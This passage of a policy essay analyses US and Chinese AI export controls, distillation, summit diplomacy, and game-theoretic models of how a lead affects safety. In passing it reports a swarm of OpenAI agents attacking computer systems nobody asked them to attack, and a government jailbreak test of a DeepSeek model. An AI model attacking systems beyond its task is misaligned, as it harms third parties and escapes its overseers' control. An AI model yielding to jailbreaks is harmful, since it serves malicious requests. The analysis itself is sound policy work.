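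Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

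### The charge of coercion

Beijing's main objection is that the American controls politicise trade and force other countries to take part. After the November rule, the commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion".

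The details of the rule partly support this complaint. A Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully now needs an American licence to rent many of them to a Chinese customer, even if Malaysia has no objection. Data centres in the United States don't need this licence, so the rule also steers business towards them.

China's own conduct makes it a poor defender of free trade. It used rare earths to extract concessions, told private companies which chips to buy, and is drafting its own controls on model weights. Its controls can also hurt countries that have no part in the dispute, such as India. Companies such as India's Reliance Industries rushed to ship goods before the restrictions announced in October 2025 took effect. The coercion charge is a fair criticism of particular American rules, but it gives third countries little reason to prefer China's rules.

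### Southeast Asia, the Gulf and the equipment allies

The November rule was a shock to countries that had built an industry on hosting AI chips. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about $94 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The day after the announcement, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom, fell nearly 20 per cent. Singapore began talks with American officials to keep chips available to legitimate businesses.

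American-owned data centres keep easier access to chips in these countries, so local operators lose ground to them as well as losing Chinese customers. Chan notes that enforcement would mean monitoring data centres across several countries. Washington needs the governments of these countries to inspect warehouses and check who is renting what, but Trump's trade war had already alienated many of them.

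The Gulf states have had more success in bargaining. They can offer cheap energy and plenty of capital, and some have given up Chinese suppliers to get American chips. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to phase out Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each. The November 2026 rule exempts recipients in the Emirates that Washington has already approved. The Emirates are the clearest case of a state changing its behaviour in return for chips, but they had no chip industry to protect and no ambition to overtake the United States.

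The United States wants the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking equipment, to give up sales to China for the sake of a common policy, but it keeps changing that policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these changes, from the Diffusion Framework to licensed H200 sales while Congress pushed for tighter rules, make it hard for the two allies to plan. Dutch officials can reasonably ask why they should block sales of chipmaking machines to China when Nvidia is allowed to sell chips there.

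Just Security argues that chipmaking equipment is the better target for controls, because a handful of allied companies make it and lithography machines are too large to smuggle in luggage. It favors treaty-level commitments with allies over arrangements that can change with a president's social media post. Allies would also expect help if China retaliated against them, since they depend on the same minerals as the United States. Chatham House expects unpredictable US policy to push middle powers towards building their own AI systems, so fewer countries would need Washington's permission.

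### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI at each summit. In May they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements are nearly identical, except that Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing "in" November (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

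The US and China still have to work out most of the procedures for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share with each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is one likely trigger for a report.

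In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced less. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more vaguely that AI should remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the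 promised session of the dialogue had taken place.

### Whether pressure helps or hurts

Some Americans think that China will accept limits on AI only if it is clearly behind. They reason that a country far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, and that a country with little hope of catching up gains more from shared rules than from racing. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, gave this view some support when he told a panel in the autumn that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for tighter measures on chips, smuggling and distillation to widen the American lead, and acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would eventually require cooperation with China.

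Chinese experts see a contradiction in asking China to cooperate on AI while trying to contain it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that political trust has to come before talks on sensitive technology, and that China would like Washington to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and Entity List designations. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), asked in effect why China should help slow AI for someone who openly wants to use the time to pull further ahead. Both sources are close to official thinking, and Sputnik is a Russian state outlet that took its quotations from Chinese state media, but Xiang's question is a good one regardless of who asks it. Trump made it harder to answer in September when he said that the United States was leading "by a lot"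 and would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Neither view holds in its strongest form. In November 2024, after two years of chip controls, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The September agreement came less than three weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen two days after the new chip rule. So controls do not make agreement impossible, but they have not led China to accept any limit on how fast it develops AI. The United States has not offered one either.

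The measures the two governments have agreed on so far require little trust. Each government benefits from a warning about a runaway AI agent, whatever it thinks of the other's export policy. Limits on training would require more trust, because each side would have to believe that the other was complying.

Politics in Washington may also matter more than the controls themselves. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing sees an internal fight and does not know whom to talk to. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Trump to prevent further controls. Her argument implies that pressure does keep China talking, but mainly about the controls.

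### Trading chips for restraint

Jiang's condition implies a possible bargain in which Washington relaxes its controls and China accepts limits on AI in return. The Trump administration has already treated controls as negotiable, but it has used them to secure minerals and trade deals. Just Security accepts that chip access can be useful leverage. It objects mostly to what Washington would get in return, arguing that advanced chips are too important to exchange for soybean purchases.

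H200s would be a weak offer because Beijing already keeps most of them out. Blackwell chips would be a weaker offer than before because Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell them to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Beijing has little reason to make concessions for something it expects to get by waiting. It would probably care more about chipmaking equipment, a permanent end to the Affiliates Rule, or rented computing power.

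Washington also cannot take back equipment and chips if China breaks its promise. Rented computing power is safer to trade because the owner can cut off the customer. Under the November rule, BIS decides case by case whether large foreign data centres may serve Chinese companies, so it could in principle grant licences that last only as long as China keeps its side of a bargain. China would worry that a later administration might withdraw the licences even if China complied.

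Washington would also need to ask for something it can check. A cap on training compute would require inspectors or monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres. A promise not to publish the weights of models that are unusually good at cyberattacks would be much easier to verify, because anyone can see whether a model is available for download. Beijing's draft export controls would give it the legal means to keep such a promise, and its stated worry about attacks on critical infrastructure gives it a motive. A lab could still use an unpublished model in secret, so such a promise would limit the spread of dangerous models but not slow their development.

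## Do these measures freeze existing leads?

The Chinese government suspects that the United States wants to keep China in second place, and some American supporters of the controls describe their aim in similar terms. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. The argument is that with fewer chips, Chinese labs can do less research of their own. If they also can't steal or distil American models, they lose the shortcut that has partly made up for the missing chips. American labs would meanwhile keep advancing, so the present ranking would persist.

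Most of the argument is about the size of the gap, which can double or halve without changing the ranking. The main supporters do not expect even the ranking to be permanent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a gap of more than two years was not feasible and that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030.

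### The lead as time for safety

Amodei began his case in that interview by agreeing with an argument that opponents of AI regulation often use, that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. If the two countries are neck and neck, both will rationally keep pushing, because the technology is worth so much economically and militarily. Nobody can pass a law that binds both countries, the way a government can bind rival companies at home.

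A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, while export controls widen the gap without this drawback. Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front, though he added that the plan might not work. The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, had similarly argued that every month of lead would matter for safety because a tight race would force both sides to drop their caution.

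Anthropic's 2026 paper added that the lead should reinforce itself, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. The company expects this effect to strengthen as AI models do more of the research. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match the abilities of that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

By September 2026 Amodei was asking American companies to use such a lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies take in outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian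 ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He considered a pause in 2023 pointless because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

The same essay asked Washington for tighter measures on chips, smuggling and distillation, NDTV reported. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also lists chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres outside China. These measures are tied to the slowdown Amodei proposes, because he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The lead in late 2026 was probably four to eight months, well short of the year or two he wanted to gain, so his plan needs the lead to grow first or China to slow down as well.

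### A model of the gap

A small model with invented numbers shows when the gap grows. Suppose the leader advances by one unit of capability a month and the follower, working alone, by 0.7. Copying the leader's models lets the follower keep up at a distance of four units. If *a* is the leader's speed, *b* the follower's and G₀ the starting gap, the gap after *t* months is:

G = G₀ + (a − b) × t

In this example, copying keeps the gap at four units because it lets the follower effectively move at the leader's speed. If copying stops completely, the gap grows by 0.3 units a month and reaches 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 11.2 units after two years.

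The next table varies the follower's own speed, which depends partly on its supply of chips.

| Follower's own speed | Gap after 24 months if copying continues | Gap after 24 months if copying stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (as many chips as it can use) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 11.2 |

Neither policy widens the gap by itself in this example. Chip controls have no visible effect as long as the follower can copy its way back to four units, and if the follower can do research as fast as the leader, a ban on copying merely preserves the existing gap. This is the best reason for pursuing both policies at once. It also supports Anthropic's view that distillation has hidden the effect of the chip controls. Real copying is less perfect than in the example, so each measure should have some effect alone.

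If the leader stops for six months to work on safety after two years without copying, the follower gains 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 units, and the gap falls from 11.2 to 7. If the leader had taken the same pause at the start, with a gap of four, it would have ended up 0.2 units behind. But this buffer takes time to build in the model, and six months after copying stops, the gap is only 5.8. If Amodei is right that the dangerous period has already begun, most of the extra lead would arrive late.

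Measuring a lead in months can be misleading during a pause. Just before the pause, the lead is 11.2 months. When the six-month pause ends, the follower is seven units behind, at a level the leader passed seven months before it stopped, so the lead is 7 + 6 = 13 months. The lead in months has grown even though the follower has caught up considerably. A government that watched only that figure would conclude that the pause had not helped the follower catch up.

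A leader can also slow down without losing ground. If it cuts its speed from 1 to 0.7, its lead stays the same whether or not the follower copies. Over 24 months, the leader would make the progress that would have taken 16.8 months at full speed, which gives safety researchers an extra 7.2 months. Chip controls let the leader slow down further by slowing the follower's own research.

### Faster research, Chinese chips and theft

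In the model, AI that speeds up AI research would greatly widen the gap in capability but hardly lengthen the lead in months. Suppose each unit of capability adds 5 per cent of the original speed, and the follower always works at 70 per cent of the speed a leader would have at the same level. After two years without copying, the gap is about 29 units, compared with 11.2 without the speed-up, and the lead is just under 12 months.

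The gap depends on who can use the leader's models as research tools. If the follower can rent them and gets the same speed-up as the leader, the gap after two years is about 18 units. Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their own research. This differs from distillation because the lab may never train on the models' answers. It might, for example, have a model write and debug its training software. Checks on customers' identities would hinder both practices, but a filter designed to spot distillation might miss requests for ordinary programming help.

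*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits on this same acceleration to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors largely by themselves. In the model, a leader that holds its speed at 1 while the follower accelerates loses its whole lead in about three years. The limits would therefore remove the mechanism that Anthropic expected to make the lead last. A leader under such limits could stay ahead only if China accepted similar ones or had so few chips that its own acceleration stayed weak.

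Chinese progress in chipmaking closes the gap more slowly but could be harder to stop. If the follower's speed starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.02 a month as its factories improve, it matches the leader's speed at month 15, when the gap peaks at 6.25 units. The gap disappears at month 40. This rate is invented and faster than anything Huawei has managed so far, but the example shows why controls on chipmaking equipment matter more to a long lead than limits on finished chips, which restrict only the follower's present stock.

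Stealing the leader's model weights can close the gap in a day. If the follower steals the leader's best model after two years, it gets everything the leader gained in that time and needs only the chips to run it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model is not very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one is much harder, because its makers designed it for their own computers and methods. The follower would therefore probably start falling behind again after the theft. Amodei thought keeping the best models out of a determined state's hands for two years would be "quite challenging", even with the government's help.

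### A follower behind a slower leader

If Chinese labs depend on American ones for part of their progress, an American slowdown also slows China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs.

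Distillation is only one part of that advantage. Chinese labs can also adopt efficiency improvements that American labs have already tested, and buy specialised training data more cheaply once someone else has paid to develop it. Researchers read each other's blog posts, and some ideas spread at parties in San Francisco. A ban on distillation would leave most of these channels open, so the figure of 11.2 units is best read as an upper limit. If a ban removed only half the benefit of copying, so that the follower advanced at a rate of 0.85, the gap after two years would be 7.6 units.

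ChinaTalk distinguishes between restricting research and delaying releases. If American companies had less compute for research, they would lose some of their lead, though probably not all of it. If they built models at the usual speed but held each one back for six more months of testing, Chinese labs would wait six months longer for something to imitate, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

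That conclusion seems right for delays in release and modest slowdowns, but weaker for a complete stop. A follower that can't copy any further can still advance through its own research, and in the model above, one that starts four units behind overtakes a paused leader in less than six months. Delaying release also does little about the dangers that arise inside the company before a model is released. Amodei's worry about AI that builds its own successors is mostly about that stage.

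Ordinary safety rules hardly need a buffer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one or two years, and argues that safety rules would use up only a tiny part of that lead. In the model, a rule that slowed the leader by 2 per cent would reduce the gap after two years from 11.2 to 10.7. Testing requirements and incident reports therefore do not have to wait for tighter export controls. The buffer matters for measures that would cause much longer delays, such as stopping a training run for months.

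### Whether the leader would spend it

The most common doubt about the plan is that nobody will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. Qian, the GovAI researcher, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and no one had a clear answer. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Like Sullivan's 2022 aim, this goal doesn't specify when the lead would be large enough to slow down. Qian also argues that Washington's anxiety comes only partly from measured gaps between models. People there also worry about Chinese strengths in other areas, many of which have little to do with frontier AI, and a wider lead on benchmarks would not remove that worry.

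American officials have mostly treated the lead as a reason to move fast. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they think the alternative is falling behind.

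Some evidence points the other way. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they supported pacing soon after Amodei's September essay, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the government to help develop the tools for it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei announced a delay of about six weeks in training the company's next AI system. If every American company did the same, the follower in the model would gain about one unit. A delay at one company gives up much less of the national lead, because the other American labs keep working.

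A government could answer Qian's objection by committing in advance to use its lead to slow down, for example with a law that slows the largest training runs whenever the measured lead exceeds nine months. Independent testers would have to measure the lead, and the estimates in late 2026 differed by a factor of two. A cautious official would use the smallest one. Still, a known rule would give other countries and the public some reason to believe that the lead was for safety. At present they have only the word of companies and politicians who also have other reasons for wanting the lead.

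### What race models imply about large and small gaps

Game theory gives some support to the idea that a bigger gap makes the leader safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

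Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth it as long as:

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, and complete safety once the gap is as large as the enmity. The probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*:

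| Leader's gap (Δ) | Disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Disaster if enmity is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Amodei's argument corresponds to moving down a column. But measures that widen the gap may also increase enmity, which moves the result to the right. If controls raised the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.4 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, even though its lead had doubled. In this model, controls help only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity on such a scale, so the formula cannot be used to tell whether the present policy meets this condition.

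A bigger difficulty in applying the model to export controls is that it depends on the gap between the first and second teams, and the second team is usually another American company. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked behind both Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on one leading index. Setting Moonshot back by a year would not make OpenAI less of a competitive threat to Anthropic. It would only make it easier for Congress to restrain both companies without fear of China catching up. A longer lead over China therefore does not improve safety until the American companies agree on limits or the government imposes them.

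In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the same problem with two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The model is about companies, but they think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. If the risk from a race is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start with equal capability cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would do better by racing. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is not stable. Between these limits, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on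 what it expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Speeding up safety research to *g* = 0.8 lowers them to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms would slow down for a much smaller danger.

In the cooperative outcome, a leader that slows down loses its lead. It holds back while the follower races until the two are level, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, it would earn more by racing all along. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down would earn the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing, a small difference but enough to prevent the slowdown.

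This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants both safety and a permanent lead, but the follower in the model has as many chips as the leader. A follower short of chips would catch up more slowly, so the leader could wait longer before losing its position, which is the advantage Amodei hopes for. The result also suggests that the leader could eventually give up some of its lead in return for a common limit, provided the follower also fears a disaster.

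The two models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams cut safety more when they know how close their rivals are, at least when enmity is high. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a large advantage before anyone notices. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while firms in the newer one watch each other and can respond. Real developers watch each other, so the second result looks more useful for policy. It also suggests a drawback to withholding models to prevent copying. China would have less to distil, but it would also be less able to see whether American labs were slowing down.

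Experiments offer only weak evidence so far. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

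When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. But the effect disappeared for players who had just moved unsafely, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. The players were ordinary participants, not companies or governments.

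If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a wider gap would make the leader more careful and the follower less so. The follower's carelessness could be dangerous, because even a Chinese model a year behind the frontier could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Armstrong and colleagues leave this risk out of their model by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An extra year of safety research by American labs is worth more if Chinese labs can use the results. Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

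### Leads among American companies

Rules that keep China behind could also protect the leading American companies from competitors at home. Restrictions on copying are more likely to do this than export controls. Export controls do not stop a start-up in Texas from buying chips, and they may help it by reducing competition for chips from some large Chinese customers. The distillation bills would punish only foreigners, but the AI companies' terms of service and technical defences against copying apply to everyone. If the start-up can do research at 70 per cent of OpenAI's speed and cannot copy, it falls behind in the same way as the follower in the model.

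Chinese open-weight models currently give such companies another way to keep up, which is one reason many of them oppose restricting those models. China's commerce ministry, which has its own interest in this complaint, accuses the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS. The accusation is a weak criticism of the chip policy, since half a dozen American companies compete fiercely using the same chips, but it would be stronger if Washington blocked both distillation and Chinese open models.

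An agreement on pacing could freeze the ranking of companies more literally than any export rule. If the government let every company improve its models by the same amount each year, the company in first place would stay there. An agreement between rival firms to improve their products more slowly would also closely resemble a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

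A limit on everyone's rate of progress preserves the gaps between companies, while a limit that binds only companies at the frontier lets the others catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome. Limiting only the frontier is fairer to newcomers and harder to dismiss as self-interest, but it leaves more companies tied for the lead, and Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams usually make a race more dangerous. Promoting competition therefore conflicts to some extent with safety, and a law would have to impose the restraint that a lack of competitors might otherwise provide.

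Some company leaders admit that concentration of power is itself a danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the power AI firms might acquire with that of the East India Company and doubts that either companies or governments can safely have full control of AI. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI named excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of two major risks. Both men deserve credit for admitting this, but neither has proposed letting smaller companies train on answers from his own company's models.

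### Countries outside the contest

The measures also affect countries that do not want to race. In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. He says membership should be as attractive as possible, the disadvantages of staying outside should be clear, and countries not yet close to the coalition's values could join later if they met its standards. This is more generous than the Diffusion Framework's fixed national caps, but the members would set the standards, and the United States would have most of the chips.

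Kumari argues that other countries could lose influence over AI rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. Access to chips does not solve this by itself, because a member state could run American models in its own data centres and still depend on American companies for the next version. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made no exception for allies. A coalition that guaranteed its members access to models and gave them a vote on when to slow down would answer much of the objection, but the United States would have to give up some of the freedom of action its lead now gives it.

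### A rival that fears permanent inferiority

The most serious danger in a successful policy is that China might use sabotage or force before the American lead became decisive. The political scientist James Fearon explained the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a peaceful deal, but the one that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to respect the deal later, when it will be strong enough to demand more. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still can. In a much simplified form, it gains from fighting if:

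present strength − cost of fighting > expected future strength

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects to get its way in 45 per cent of disputes today and in 20 per cent once its rival has much better AI. If its losses from fighting now are equivalent to 15 points, it is left with 30, which is more than 20, so it does better to fight. If the losses are equivalent to 30 points, it is left with 15 and should wait. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several explanations of war share this structure, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A slow decline gives both sides time to adjust their bargain as their strength changes.

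Some supporters of the controls describe such a shift. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. An official in Beijing who believes that has a strong reason to prevent it. According to KPBS, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political security and critical infrastructure. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Bauschard writes that Beijing could see a huge American lead as "a closing window".

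Taiwan would be a tempting target for this purpose because a war there would cut off the leader's supply of new chips from TSMC but not Huawei's supply from Chinese factories. However, American companies would keep the chips they already had, and China would lose an enormous amount of trade and many lives. The condition above is very unlikely to hold at the present gap of four to eight months. A lead of that size does not threaten China's nuclear deterrent, and China can already put pressure on Washington with smaller losses by withholding rare earths.

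Sabotage is more plausible because it is cheaper and easier to deny. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let another dominate AI without interfering. They expect that a state openly seeking dominance would face cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, physical attacks on its data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace, much as nuclear deterrence does, because each side would know the other could ruin its attempt.

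The comparison with nuclear deterrence is doubtful in some respects. A missile launch is obvious, but a rival's spies may miss or misunderstand a company's breakthrough. A sabotaged training run might also look like an ordinary software failure, so its target might not recognize it as a warning. Still, the argument does identify a limit on the freezing strategy, because the danger of an attack grows with the benefit of the lead. A lead of a few months gives China little reason to risk attacking, while a lead that seemed about to become permanent would give it a strong one.

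Supporters can reply that equality is not safe either. If AI speeds up AI research, two countries that are level today could be far apart a year later, and each would fear that the other was about to pull away. By Fearon's logic, that fear is enough to cause trouble. A Chinese lead would also put the United States in China's current position. This reply is sound, but it suggests that the speed of change is more dangerous than the size of the present gap, which favours limiting self-accelerating research over widening the lead as fast as possible.

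The leader could also try to make being behind less frightening. Amodei suggested in 2025 that American companies could let Chinese customers use powerful models over the internet for work such as drug development, while blocking requests about weapons or finding nuclear submarines. He wanted the United States to negotiate from strength about how the whole world would share the benefits. This arrangement has the problem Fearon described, because a provider can cut off an online service at any moment and China could not enforce the promise. If it began while the gap was still small, Beijing would have some evidence of whether Washington kept its word.
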